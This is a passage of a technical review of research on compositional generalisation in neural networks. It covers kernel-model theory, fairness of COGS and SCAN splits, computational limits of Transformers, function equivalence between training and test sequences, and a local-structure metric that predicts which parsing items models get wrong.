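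The theory assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

Let s₀, s₁ and s₂ be the similarity of inputs that share zero, one or two components. If the model has never seen x and y together, no training input shares both with the new input, so s₂ plays no part in the prediction. What remains is

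f(x, y) = c + g(x) + h(y)

Here c is s₀ times the sum of all the weights. The term g(x) is (s₁ − s₀) times the summed weights of the training inputs that contain x, and h(y) is the same for y. For an unseen pair, the model can only add a value for x to a value for y, however complicated the pattern in its training data. Its prediction for a training pair also includes a value for the pair itself, which lets the model fit any training set.

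When inputs have more components, the model adds up a value for each familiar component and each familiar combination of components (a conjunction) in the new input. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity.

The result rules out some simple reasoning, such as inferring that A goes with C because both go with B. Suppose A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another. A model trained on some pairs must judge whether the items in a new pair belong together, and a positive score means that they do. If the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC are all new, the scores of AC and DF must have the same sum as the scores of AF and DC, because each sum adds up the same values for A, C, D and F. The correct scores are positive for AC and DF and negative for AF and DC, so the model gets at least one of the four wrong.

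A kernel model can solve ranking, even though it looks like a similar problem. If A beats B and B beats C, the model can give each item a strength and compare A with C by subtracting one strength from the other.

Even when a task can be solved by addition, the model may fail because of the training data. Lippl and Stachenfeld name two such failures. One is a memorisation leak, in which the model learns the right rule but also memorises part of each training answer. For example, if the task is to add the hidden values of two symbols and the correct answer for a training pair is 7, the model may get 6 from the symbols and 1 from a value stored for that pair. A new pair has no stored value, so the model's prediction is too low.

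A model with a shortcut bias relies on a correlation that holds in the training set but not in the test set. One of their tasks, in which the context decides which feature matters, shows how this can happen. For example, a rule might sort objects by colour on weekdays (red left, blue right) and by shape at weekends (round left, square right). If the split holds out every object that is both blue and round, all the blue objects in training are square, so they go right on any day. A model that learns "blue goes right" will then be wrong about blue, round objects at weekends. The model could still learn the intended rule, because training includes blue objects on weekdays and round objects at weekends.

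Lippl and Stachenfeld found that the theory also described deep image networks, including Vision Transformers, trained on tasks of this additive type. It applies less directly to language models because it assumes fixed internal representations, and language models change theirs as they learn. A language model is also unlikely to treat all words as equally similar, since "cat" has more in common with "dog" than with "Tuesday". So the proof shows that a learner can fit its training set perfectly, represent every component separately and still be unable to combine them as the task requires, but it doesn't rule out a large Transformer working out that A goes with C.

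*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) derives a set of sufficient conditions for compositional generalisation. Lippl and Stachenfeld point out that designers can guarantee it by restricting how a network combines components, for example to adding one value for each, but that such a network can learn very few tasks.

### Fair and unfair tasks

Wu and colleagues asked when a test of composition is fair and when it "implicitly contradict[s] the train set itself". *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, 2025) considers a task fair if the training data give enough evidence for the intended answer, and argues that COGS contains both fair and unfair tasks.

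In their example of a fair task, some proper names, such as "Paula", appear in training only as isolated words, and the test uses them as subjects and objects. In their example of an unfair task, phrases like "on the table" modify only objects in training, and the test attaches them to subjects. A small Transformer trained from scratch on COGS got 98% of the name items right and none of the phrase items.

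Other names appear in training as both subjects and objects, so the name test contains no new sentence patterns. The model only has to recognise that "Paula" is a name. Jabbar and colleagues suspected that it did so from the isolated entry for "Paula", whose logical formula has the same format as those of other names. To check, they gave "Paula" a formula in the format of a verb like "smile". On Wu and colleagues' revised version of COGS, accuracy fell from 92% to 3% with "Paula" as subject and from 81% to 19% with "Paula" as object.

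They then restored the formula but removed every name from subject position in the training data. Accuracy was 22% for subjects and 40% for objects. The missing position can't fully explain the drop, because accuracy on objects halved too, even though names still appeared as objects in training. Removing the names also made the training set smaller, although the researchers trained for twice as long to compensate.

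The phrase task has this kind of gap from the start. When Jabbar and colleagues added subjects with "beside" phrases but kept "in" and "on" phrases restricted to objects, accuracy rose from 4% to 87%.

They compare the original gap to the English adjective "asleep". We can say "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat". Someone who has only heard an adjective after "is" can't tell whether it behaves like "sleepy", which fits in both places, or like "asleep". In the same way, the COGS training set is consistent with a language in which "on the table" can only modify objects. A model that learned that language and composed its sentences perfectly would still fail the test, so a score of zero doesn't show that the model can't compose.

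Success on the fair task isn't strong evidence of composition either. Once the model has classified "Paula" as a name, it only has to fill a familiar template, so the test is close to an ordinary random split. Benchmark designers therefore have to leave enough evidence in training to make the task fair, but not so much that it becomes trivial.

One reply is that people generalise in this way without direct evidence. In an experiment discussed by Jabbar and colleagues, Kim and Smolensky (2024) taught adults a small invented language, using training examples in which adjectives modified only objects. When the adults later had to describe a scene that called for an adjective on the subject, they produced one significantly more often than chance. Jabbar and colleagues object that adults are a poor comparison for a network trained from scratch, because they already know a language and have had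 long practice in learning from a few examples. They would rather test pretrained models. One such model, T5-base, which has 220 million parameters, got 76% on the phrase task. However, T5's pretraining data almost certainly included many sentences with such phrases in the subject, so the structure isn't new to it.

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) make a stronger reply in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*. They trace the idea of fairness to Geiger and colleagues, who in 2019 defined a fair training set as one that shows every operation with every form of input it will have to handle. Moisio and colleagues agree that such a training set is sufficient for a fair test but deny that it is necessary, because requiring it would rule out any test of new structures.

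They then showed that a model can pass the phrase test without seeing such a phrase in a subject. They added other kinds of noun phrase to the COGS training set, such as "a big dog" and "a mouse that walked", and used them as both subjects and objects. Each row of the table keeps the additions from the rows above it.

| Added to the training set | Accuracy on "on the table" phrases in subjects |
|---|---|
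| Nothing new in structure | 1.7% |
| Phrases like "eating a bone", in subjects | 6.2% |
| The same phrases in objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, like "that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plural nouns | 69.3% |
| New verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

Moisio and colleagues attribute the improvement to variety in the training data, which they say teaches the model that subjects and objects can be the same kinds of phrase. The new tenses add no variety to noun phrases, and the small gain from them is well within the variation between training runs. The amount of data doesn't explain the improvement, because the models in the first and last rows trained on about the same number of words.

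Moisio and colleagues found a similar pattern in 120 versions of SCAN. Accuracy on a held-out verb and on two held-out structures rose from 0–3% to 60–90% as they added more verbs or structures of the same type to the training set. Compound divergence rose too, although Google had found that higher divergence went with lower accuracy on CFQ. In Google's splits, higher divergence mostly meant that the test contained more new combinations. Moisio and colleagues kept the test the same and raised divergence by adding variety to the training set, which made the test easier.

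These results count against the claim that the phrase task is unfair in principle. Even the richest training set is logically consistent with a ban on "on the table" in subjects, yet the models mostly generalised as intended. But the results support Jabbar and colleagues' reading of the original scores. The same type of network scored near zero or above 90% depending on what else was in the training set, so the zero on COGS is weak evidence about whether Transformers can compose. All of these experiments used small networks trained from scratch. Moisio and colleagues think it likely that, with real text, new structures are barely harder than new words, but they have not tested this.

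### What a finite test can establish

Even a fair task with ample training evidence has a finite number of test items, while a grammatical rule has no limit on depth. Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, defines structural generalisation as the ability to evaluate every expression a set of rules can produce, at any depth. COGS tests nesting up to depth 12, so a system that works up to depth 12 and fails at 13 gets the same score as one that has learned the rule. Wei concludes that no benchmark score, however high, is evidence that a model has learned the rule.

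Wei also argues that a Transformer can't learn the rule at all. A Transformer that answers directly passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Evaluating nested statements built from "and", "or" and "not" is too hard for any such network if TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of computation, are different. Most theorists believe they are, but nobody has proved it.

Writing out intermediate steps lets a Transformer compute far more in principle. For what it can learn, Wei relies on a theorem by Kraus and colleagues (2026) about models with a finite vocabulary and standard position encodings. By this theorem, even with written steps, such models can't learn a task outside TC⁰ in a way that extends to all lengths, so what they learn must differ from the task's rule on infinitely many inputs.

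If these assumptions hold, the proof applies to Transformers of any size, including large language models. But it doesn't establish the depth at which errors begin. A model that fails only beyond depth 1,000 would satisfy the theorem and never make such an error on ordinary text, where, as Wei notes, nesting rarely goes deeper than five. By Wei's definition, a parser programmed with the right rules counts as having the ability, yet on a real computer it too will run out of memory at some depth.

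Wei is right that a finite test can't prove that a model follows an unlimited rule, but no finite set of observations can. A test can still make the rule more probable by ruling out alternatives. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer to 90% of deep items. The chance that it gets 50 independent items right is 0.9^50, about 0.5%. If a model gets all 50 right, the result favours a rule that works at those depths over the shortcut by a factor of about 190. The result doesn't distinguish the rule from a substitute that is perfect up to depth 12. But if training stopped at depth 2, it is hard to see why a model would learn a substitute that first fails at depth 13.

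In one of Wei's own examples, a finite test revealed that a model had learned a substitute for the intended rule. Researchers gave T5 extra training examples with deeper nesting, and it learned to handle nested phrases only up to the depth of those examples. They found this limit by testing the model on deeper nesting.

On SLOG, a successor to COGS that focuses on new structures, Transformers score 40.6%, while a system with hand-written rules for combining meanings scores 70.8%. Wei also points out that the second system only has to learn where to apply the rules, so the two scores don't compare how well the systems learn from data. Adding test items would not remove this difference between the systems.

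Deeply nested test examples don't necessarily rule out shortcuts. Suppose a generator builds statements like "false or (true and (false or true))" by randomly picking "and" or "or", and "true" or "false", at each level. The outermost level determines the answer half the time, because "false and ..." is always false and "true or ..." is always true. A program that reads only the five outermost levels can therefore determine the answer for 31 out of 32 such statements, or 97%, even if they are 12 levels deep. If the generator used "exactly one of" instead of "and" and "or", every level would affect the answer and this shortcut would stop working.

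## Small models trained from scratch: unseen sequences that compute a familiar function

Suppose one module adds 1 to a number, another adds 2 and a third adds 3. Each task applies two modules in order and can use the same module twice, so there are nine tasks. The task (1,3) adds 1 and then 3, so it turns 10 into 14. A researcher trains a model on six of the tasks and tests it on the other three, which are (1,3), (2,1) and (3,3).

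| Total added | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1,1) | none |
| 3 | (1,2) | (2,1) |
| 4 | (2,2), (3,1) | (1,3) |
| 5 | (2,3), (3,2) | none |
| 6 | none | (3,3) |

None of the three test tasks appears in training, but two of them compute a familiar function. A model could store one total for each training task, ignore the order of the modules and still get (1,3) and (2,1) right. Only (3,3) requires a total that no training task gives. A model could therefore score two out of three, which might look like partial success at composition, without learning what any single module does.

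Pruthi and colleagues looked for this effect in small Transformers. They trained the models from scratch, so they knew every sequence of modules in each model's training data.

### Measuring equivalence and coverage

Two sequences of modules are composition-equivalent over a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. Sequences that are equivalent to each other form an equivalence class, like the rows of the table above. The degree of shared equivalence is

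δ = (test sequences whose class includes a training sequence) ÷ (all test sequences)

In the addition example, δ is 2/3. The remaining third is the share of the test that needs a new function.

Module coverage is how far modules appear in the same positions and next to the same neighbours in training as in testing. Pruthi and colleagues measure departures from it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For position j, it is

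D_j = Σ_i q_j(i) × ln(q_j(i) / p_j(i))

Here p_j(i) is the share of training sequences with module i in position j, and q_j(i) is the same share for test sequences. The position-wise shift is the average of D_j over all positions. It is zero if the shares match, and infinite if the test puts a module in a position where it never appeared in training.

In the addition example, each module comes first in a third of the training tasks and a third of the test tasks, so D₁ is 0. The module that adds 3 comes second in one of the six training tasks but in two of the three test tasks, which contributes 2/3 × ln 4, or 0.92, to D₂. The other modules contribute nothing, so the average over the two positions is 0.46. A model may therefore fail on (3,3) because adding 6 is new, or because the module that adds 3 rarely came second in training.

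The pair-wise shift applies the same formula to neighbouring pairs of modules. For tasks with only two modules, this shift is always infinite because each test task is a pair missing from the training data. But a longer sequence can be new even if the training data contains all its neighbouring pairs.

### Lookup tables and string operations

The first of the two datasets, uniform, has six modules that work like lookup tables. Each module replaces every letter of the alphabet with a different letter, and no two letters have the same replacement. The inputs are strings of six different letters. Because the tables are random, two sequences of modules almost never compute the same function. Pruthi and colleagues compared every pair of sequences on 1,000 strings and found no duplicates.

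The other dataset, called diverse, has six string operations:

- Sort puts the letters in alphabetical order.
- Shift moves each letter forward by one, and turns z into a.
- Filter keeps only the vowels.
- Mode returns the most frequent letter, or the alphabetically first one in a tie.
- Concatenate joins two strings.
- Union joins two strings but keeps only one copy of each letter.

Many different sequences of these operations give the same output on some or all inputs. Sort and mode give the same result in either order for every input, because sorting a string doesn't change its mode and sorting the single letter that mode returns has no effect. Other equivalences hold only for some inputs. Sort and shift give the same result in either order unless the string contains a z, and 77% of strings with six different letters have no z. Concatenate and union agree if the two strings have no letter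 in common, which is true of about 17% of random pairs.

Each sequence has two to six modules, with none repeated. For each length, the researchers trained models on a random 80% of the sequences and tested them on the other 20%. This gave 24 training sequences and 6 test sequences for length two, rising to 576 and 144 for length six. In a second version, they padded every sequence to seven places with identity modules, which return their input unchanged.

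Direct models learned only from final outputs, while step-by-step models also learned from the output of each module. An answer counted as correct only if the whole output was right.

### Direct models on new functions

On the lookup tables without identity modules, direct models got 0% of the unseen sequences right at every length from two to six, although they were 90% to 100% accurate when applying the training sequences to new strings. A Transformer with 12 layers instead of 3 showed the same pattern.

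Adding identity modules raised the direct models' accuracy on unseen sequences to nearly 100%. With six lookup tables and one identity, the identity can go in any of seven places without affecting the output, so the 5,040 possible sequences compute only 720 functions. In a random 80/20 split, the chance that all seven versions of a function are in the test set is 0.2⁷, or about one in 78,000. Almost every test sequence therefore has an equivalent in training. A researcher who added identity modules only to make all inputs the same length would end up testing mostly functions that the model had already seen in training.

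On the string operations, direct models were nearly perfect with identity modules. Without identity modules, they still solved a substantial share of the unseen sequences, especially those with four to six modules. Step-by-step models were close to perfect in all of these tests, including the lookup tables without identity modules.

The direct models failed on the lookup tables even though the training data determined the answers, assuming each module does the same thing in every sequence. Suppose the test asks for A then B, and training includes A then C, D then C, and D then B. C never maps two letters to one, so if "A then C" gives the same result for one letter as "D then C" gives for another, A and D must have produced the same letter in between. B will then give the same result after either, so the answer for "A then B" on the first letter is the same as the answer for "D then B" on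 the second, which training includes.

With 24 of the 30 two-module sequences in training, such a route to the answer almost always exists. The route is a swap like those Chang and colleagues studied, but it is weakly supported because a given D has at most three possible Cs. Chang and colleagues' models also learned weakly supported swaps slowly. So the 0% score shows a limit in what these networks learned from the data, and a learner with a stronger preference for reusable modules could have done better.

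### How accuracy changes with the overlap

The random splits compare very different collections of modules, so Pruthi and colleagues also varied the shared equivalence within one dataset. They ran all 720 sequences of the six string operations on 1,000 inputs and linked any two sequences whose outputs matched on at least 1% of the inputs. They treated each linked cluster as a class, which gave 14 classes.

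In the split with no shared equivalence, each equivalence class was entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. To increase sharing, the researchers swapped about half the members of a test class with members of a training class, keeping the test set the same size. Direct models' accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly 80%.

| Shared equivalence | Accuracy on unseen sequences |
|---|---|
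| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Accuracy rose slowly at first and then steeply. One likely reason is that accuracy was often low on small classes even when they were shared, because the training data contained only a few of their members. In a related experiment with lookup tables and one identity module, models had to see four or five of the seven versions of a function before they could handle the others. Recognising that a new sequence computes a familiar function is itself a limited form of generalisation, and a model must do this before it can use the function.

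The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a pretrained model with about a billion parameters, on the string operations, so the effect is not confined to small models trained from scratch.

A 1% match is a loose standard for calling two sequences equivalent, so Pruthi and colleagues repeated the experiment with stricter ones.

| Match needed to link two sequences | Accuracy, no shared classes | Accuracy, all classes shared |
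|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 4% | 70% |
| 25% of inputs | 8% | 73% |
| 50% of inputs | 28% | 84% |
| 75% of inputs | 68% | 88% |
| 95% of inputs | 84% | 91% |

Under the strictest standard, two sequences that agree on 90% of inputs may belong to different classes. A split with "no shared classes" can then include a test sequence that computes nearly the same function as a training sequence. Sharing a class with a training sequence seems to matter little under this standard, but the researchers conclude that a high threshold hides much of the overlap and makes the model look better at composition than it is.

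The scores in the table's middle column are about what we'd expect from models that substitute familiar functions, though they don't prove that the models work this way. If a split shares no classes at a given threshold, no test sequence matches any single training sequence more often than the threshold allows. A model that answered each test task by carrying out the closest training task would therefore score no higher than the threshold. At the four higher thresholds, the scores are all below the threshold. At 1% the score is slightly above it, but other runs with the same threshold scored between 0.4% and 1.8%.

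The loose standard can put two sequences in the same class even if they never agree. If A matches B on a few inputs and B matches C on a few others, all three are grouped together. Sequences in the same class also tend to be written similarly. In one class, most end with a shift after a union or a concatenation, while in another they usually end with union and then concatenate. Keeping a class out of training therefore removes many sequences with a particular ending, and some of the drop in accuracy may come from the model seeing fewer of those endings.

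The lookup tables are a cleaner test because their classes depend only on the identity module's position. Accuracy again rose as more classes were shared. For models with absolute position encoding, accuracy stopped rising once about half the classes were shared, and most of the remaining errors were on sequences that began with an identity module, which suggests that coverage had an effect.

### Modules in unfamiliar places

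To measure that effect, Pruthi and colleagues sampled sequences that favoured half of the modules at each position in training and the other half in testing. At the strongest setting, a favoured module had 220 times the sampling weight of the others. The accuracy of both direct and step-by-step models fell steadily as the position-wise shift increased. A step-by-step model that is almost perfect on a random split can therefore fail when familiar modules appear in positions where they were rare in training.

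Biased sampling also repeats sequences. At the strongest setting, a sample of 360 contained only 50 different sequences, which could itself have lowered accuracy. The researchers therefore trained comparison models on equally few sequences, without the bias. The shift in position still had an effect on the string operations, though a smaller one, and it accounted for almost all of the decline on the lookup tables.

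On lookup tables, models handled shifts in neighbouring pairs until some test pairs were missing from training altogether, but on string operations, accuracy fell as soon as the pairs became less similar. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that models learn because of equivalence, which stop working when the usual neighbours change.

They found direct evidence of such shortcuts in the step-by-step models. On the string operations, these models sometimes gave the right final output after wrong intermediate outputs. On the lookup tables, where no shortcut was available, accuracy on the final output equalled accuracy on all the steps. Scoring only the final output can therefore overrate even a model that writes out its steps.

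Tests on a different length mix both factors. A model might train on sequences with six ordinary modules and one identity, then be tested on sequences with three ordinary modules and four identities. On the lookup tables, direct models failed at every length except the training length. On the string operations, they did well only at nearby lengths, where some functions match those seen in training. For example, keeping the vowels and sorting them often gives the same output as first taking the mode and then doing both, because a string with no vowels produces a blank either way. Step-by-step models were more robust, but also less accurate at lengths far from the training length.

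When a benchmark combines tests on the same length with tests on other lengths, its average can hide the difference between the two. The same direct model may score close to 100% on one part and 0% on the other.

### A pretrained model predicts program outputs

Pruthi and colleagues also looked for the effect in ordinary code. LiveCodeBench is a benchmark built from programming problems on contest websites, and in one of its tasks a model must predict a given program's output. The benchmark often includes several people's solutions to the same problem, which compute the same function but may use different methods.

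The researchers chose nine functions with six solutions each. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on 100,000 examples and tested it on solutions left out of the fine-tuning set. In one condition, the fine-tuning examples included none of the nine functions. In the others, they included four of the six solutions for five of the functions or for all nine. Examples from other functions in the benchmark made up the rest of the 100,000.

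Accuracy improved only slightly when fine-tuning included none of the nine functions, and substantially when it included other solutions to them. The result was the same after the researchers replaced the function names with random strings, so the model was not just linking a name to likely answers. There were exceptions, such as minLength, on which accuracy improved even when fine-tuning included none of its other solutions, perhaps because similar functions were present under different names.

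This is weaker evidence than the experiments on strings. Two solutions to one problem compute the same function, but they can also share whole lines of code, and they accept the same kind of input and produce the same range of answers. Extra training on any of these shared features could raise the score. A stronger comparison would add programs that are just as similar on the surface but compute a different function.

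The interpretation also depends on what Llama3-8B learned in pretraining. Pruthi and colleagues assume that its pretraining included no practice in predicting program outputs, and cite its accuracy before fine-tuning as support. They acknowledge that they could not control length, order or module coverage in this test, and don't claim that equivalence is the only cause of the improvement. They also leave open how far their findings extend beyond sequences, for example to nested expressions.

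### New functions that direct models can compute

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that direct models need shared equivalence to generalise. Earlier experiments support this for chains of lookup tables but not for every kind of module.

In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues trained 12-layer Transformers on chains of up to five lookup tables. Each of the five places in a chain had its own four tables and an identity function, which gave 3,125 possible chains. Models trained to output the final result directly failed to generalise to new chains even after training on 2,000 chains, while about 100 were enough for models trained to output each intermediate step.

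The direct models' average accuracy in that experiment was above zero. Pruthi and colleagues think this is because the average included chains from training, and because identity modules made some chains equivalent. The first explanation is plausible, since a model that had only memorised 2,000 of the 3,125 chains would average 64%. The second doesn't fit this version of the experiment well, because each place had different tables, so leaving one out produced a different function each time. In another version, where all five places had the same tables, Ramesh and colleagues counted only 1,365 different functions among the 3,125 chains.

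They also paired a module that replaced each symbol in a string using a lookup table with one that rearranged the symbols, and here the model generalised. With 25 modules of each kind in a fixed order, there were 625 combinations, and a direct model trained on 250 of them could handle all 625. Any two combinations differ in their replacements, their rearrangement or both, so no two compute the same function. The model had therefore learned to compute 375 new functions without seeing the intermediate string.

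Ramesh and colleagues suggest that this pairing is easier because one module acts only on the symbols and the other only on their positions. In a chain of lookup tables, the second lookup needs the result of the first, so a direct model has to carry them out in successive layers. If it has learned table F in an early layer and table G in a later one, it can compute F then G, but for G then F it needs a second copy of one of them, such as another F in a layer after G. They prove that a Transformer with enough layers can do this, but training did not produce such a solution in their experiments.

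This account is compatible with the findings on equivalence. It offers a reason why direct models fail on new chains, and the equivalence findings identify test items that a model can get right without solving that problem.

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) provides more evidence of success with new functions. Most of its models are multilayer perceptrons, which pass a list of numbers through several layers and have no built-in way to handle sequences. Each task is defined by a small network whose first layer is a weighted sum of a few modules. Each module is a table of weights, and is multiplied by a number between 0.5 and 1 before being added to the others. The model receives an input and a description of the task, and must predict the small network's output.

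The researchers define a compositional task so that different selections of modules give different functions, which means no two selections are exactly equivalent. They withheld some selections from training and scored the model on them with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. With 16 modules and up to 3 in each task, R² was between 0.95 and 1.00 for six ways of describing the task, including an instruction in words and a few input-output examples.

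Performance on withheld tasks improved with larger networks and more training tasks. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can represent the general solution with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules, whereas the number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of modules in each task. They do not prove that training will find that solution.

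They also found that a simple linear formula could identify a withheld task's modules from the internal activity of a successful network. This worked even when the task was described only by examples, although the same kind of formula could identify none of the modules from the examples themselves. Such a check can support a held-out score, because a network that had stored only the overall function would not need to represent the separate modules.

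A theorem in the same work connects this to equivalence. If a model is accurate on most tasks, the modules in a task must be recoverable from its description, provided that different tasks disagree on enough inputs. For example, the theorem guarantees recovery for at least 90% of tasks if the model is right more than 99% of the time and any two tasks agree on fewer than 80% of inputs. If two sequences compute the same function, accuracy alone is no evidence that the model distinguishes their modules.

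Redhardt and colleagues and Pruthi and colleagues agree that coverage matters. In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, models failed on withheld tasks if a module never appeared in training, or if one set of modules never appeared together with the others. In the second case, several rules can fit all the training tasks but give different answers on the withheld ones. Accuracy also dropped when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common. More data helps only if the new tasks fill such gaps in coverage. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, reached a similar conclusion for vision models, where the variety of the data mattered rather than its quantity alone.

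The disagreement over direct models is smaller than it appears, because the two groups used different kinds of composition. Redhardt and colleagues add their modules together, so no module depends on another's output, while Pruthi and colleagues apply theirs one after another. Together with the experiments on symbols and positions, these results suggest that direct models can learn new functions when the modules contribute separately, but have much more trouble when each step depends on the one before. This remains a hypothesis, because no experiment here varied only the dependence between steps while keeping the network and the amount of data the same.

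### SCAN with more verbs

Poor training coverage can also make a model look less able than it is. On SCAN's "jump" split, where training includes "jump" only as a command on its own, standard networks scored close to zero. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022), Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues kept the test set and the single "jump" example but changed the other training commands. The original training set has only three other verbs in longer commands. The researchers added new verbs, such as "swim" and "clap", that follow the same grammar, and removed enough old examples that the training set did not grow.

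Accuracy rose with the number of verbs until it was nearly perfect, both for Transformers and for an older type of recurrent network. With enough verbs, a Transformer could do well with only 2,000 training examples, compared with about 13,000 in the original. The best Transformer also scored 94.5% on a test with ten verbs, including "jump", that had each appeared only once in training, on their own. "Jump" still had the worst possible coverage, since training never put it in a longer command. So a model can still generalise despite a large coverage shift for one word if it has seen many similar words in all the usual places. Moisio and colleagues later found a similar effect in their own versions of SCAN.

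The new verbs had to appear in enough different commands, so adding words to the vocabulary was not sufficient on its own. Models struggled when 10% of the verbs had 500 longer commands each, 30% had ten each, and the other 60% had one each.

Patel and colleagues also ran a check that resembles the work on equivalence. They used the original split but made "jump" produce the same action as "walk". A Transformer became nearly perfect on the test, even though it still saw the word "jump" only once in training. "Jump twice" was a new command, but its output was the same as that of "walk twice", which was in the training data. In the experiments with extra verbs, however, the jump action never appeared in a longer training output, so the high scores there are better evidence that the model had applied a known rule to a new word.

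Larger models did worse on these small datasets but better in the experiments by Redhardt and colleagues, possibly because the training data differed. Patel and colleagues trained repeatedly on a fixed set of at most about 13,000 commands, which a large model can memorise, while Redhardt and colleagues kept drawing fresh inputs.

The order of training mattered too. Patel and colleagues first trained a Transformer on commands with 50 verbs and then fine-tuned it on the original SCAN training set. The model did very poorly on "jump" commands when fine-tuning could change the whole network, but it was nearly perfect when fine-tuning could change only the layers that represent input words and choose output symbols. The first stage of training had therefore taught the model rules that it could apply to "jump".

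## Comparisons across many splits and benchmarks

Pruthi and colleagues changed their training data and measured the effect. Other researchers score a range of models on many splits and look for what predicts success. This evidence is correlational, but it covers pretrained models and questions written by people, and it can show whether benchmarks with the same purpose lead to the same conclusion.

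### Models that fail on the same items

Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, fine-tuned the pretrained Transformers T5 and BART, in two sizes each, on more than 180 splits. The models had to turn a question into a program that finds the answer. No program appeared in both training and test, but every symbol in the test programs also occurred in training. The researchers chose datasets that models handle well under a random split, so that errors would mostly come from the new combinations.

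One of the datasets, COVR, consists of generated questions about animals in pictures. Each of its 124 grammar splits holds out certain pairs of grammar rules. For example, training may include "exists" and "or" but no program in which "exists" is an argument of "or". T5-Base still got 88.2% of the COVR test items right on average. The researchers used test accuracy to decide when to stop training, which probably raised this figure a little, but most of the new programs were clearly not hard for the model.

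| Dataset | T5-Base accuracy | Items on which all four models agree | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVR | 88.2% | 82.5% | 57.1% |
| Overnight, generated questions | 59.0% | 86.8% | 15.8% |
| Overnight, questions reworded by people | 23.6% | 76.9% | 29.3% |
| Schema2QA | 83.4% | 75.3% | 47.0% |
| ATIS (questions about flights) | 78.4% | 85.6% | 36.7% |

The models "agree" on an item if all four get it right or all four get it wrong. The last column shows how often they would agree if each model's errors fell on random items. Actual agreement was much higher, and Bogin and colleagues concluded that an item's difficulty depends much more on the item and the training set than on the model. But all four models are pretrained Transformers, so their similarity may explain some of the agreement.

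### Scoring a program by its least familiar piece

Bogin and colleagues represented each program as a graph to find out what the hard items share. Every function or value is a node, and an extra start node sits above the whole program. One kind of edge connects each function to its arguments, and another connects adjacent arguments.

A local structure is a connected piece of this graph with two to four nodes. A two-node structure is either a parent and one child or two neighbouring siblings. A three-node structure can be a chain of parent, child and grandchild, a parent with two neighbouring children, or three siblings in a row. A grandparent and grandchild alone don't count, because no edge joins them.

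The researchers' hypothesis was that a test program is hard if it contains a local structure that is missing from training, unless training has a similar one. Two structures are similar if they have the same shape and differ in the label of just one node. How similar they are then depends on how alike those two labels are:

sim(a, b) = average over context types of (contexts shared by a and b ÷ contexts that either has)

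There are four context types: the symbols that appear in training as a symbol's parents, children, left neighbours and right neighbours. The average skips any type that is empty for both symbols. Identical structures have a similarity of 1, and structures that differ in shape or in more than one label have a similarity of 0. The score for the whole test program is

easiness = min over its structures s of (max over training structures t of sim(s, t))

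Each structure in the test program gets the score of its closest match in training, and the program gets the lowest of those scores.

Suppose the training set has four programs about a photo: exists(dog), exists(cat), many(dog) and not(many(cat)). The test program is not(exists(dog)), for the question "Is there no dog?" Each function takes only one argument, so there are no siblings, and the test program has three two-node structures.

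| Structure in the test program | Closest structure in training | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| start → not | start → not | 1 |
| not → exists | not → many | 0.75 |
| exists → dog | exists → dog | 1 |

The 0.75 comes from comparing "exists" with "many". Both have "dog" and "cat" as children, so their children match completely, for a score of 1. "Exists" has only the start node as a parent, while "many" has the start node and "not", so they share one parent out of two, for a score of 0.5. The average is 0.75, which is also the easiness of the program.

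Suppose not(red(car)) replaces not(many(cat)). The training set still contains "not", "exists" and "dog", but "red" shares no parent or child with "exists". The only other candidate is start → exists, and start has nothing in common with "not" either. The easiness falls to 0, although the test program is the same and is absent from both training sets.

The rule is related to the theory by Chang and colleagues but is less strict. Their learner swaps two fragments only if they gave the same output in shared contexts, whereas this rule counts two symbols as similar if they have similar neighbours. This makes it easier to apply to real programs, but symbols with similar neighbours can mean very different things.

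### How well the rule predicts errors

Bogin and colleagues called an item easy if most of the four models got it right and hard if most got it wrong, and dropped items that split the models evenly. They measured how well the rule separated the two groups using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that the rule gives a randomly chosen easy item a higher score than a randomly chosen hard one, with tied scores counted as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

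| What the prediction uses | COVR | Overnight, generated | Overnight, reworded | Schema2QA | ATIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structures of two nodes | 93.3 | 84.6 | 67.9 | 78.9 | 75.8 |
| Structures of up to three nodes | 93.1 | 91.0 | 74.8 | 81.6 | 78.7 |
| Structures of up to four nodes | 92.1 | 88.0 | 78.4 | 79.9 | 81.4 |
| Neighbouring symbols in the written program | 88.5 | 58.2 | 52.4 | 69.7 | 69.9 |
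| Program length | 49.7 | 45.9 | 55.3 | 43.4 | 47.4 |

The best AUC for each dataset ranges from 78.4 to 93.3. This range slightly overstates how well the rule would perform in practice, because the best structure size differs between datasets and a user would have to choose one in advance. With structures of up to three nodes for every dataset, the range is 74.8 to 93.1.

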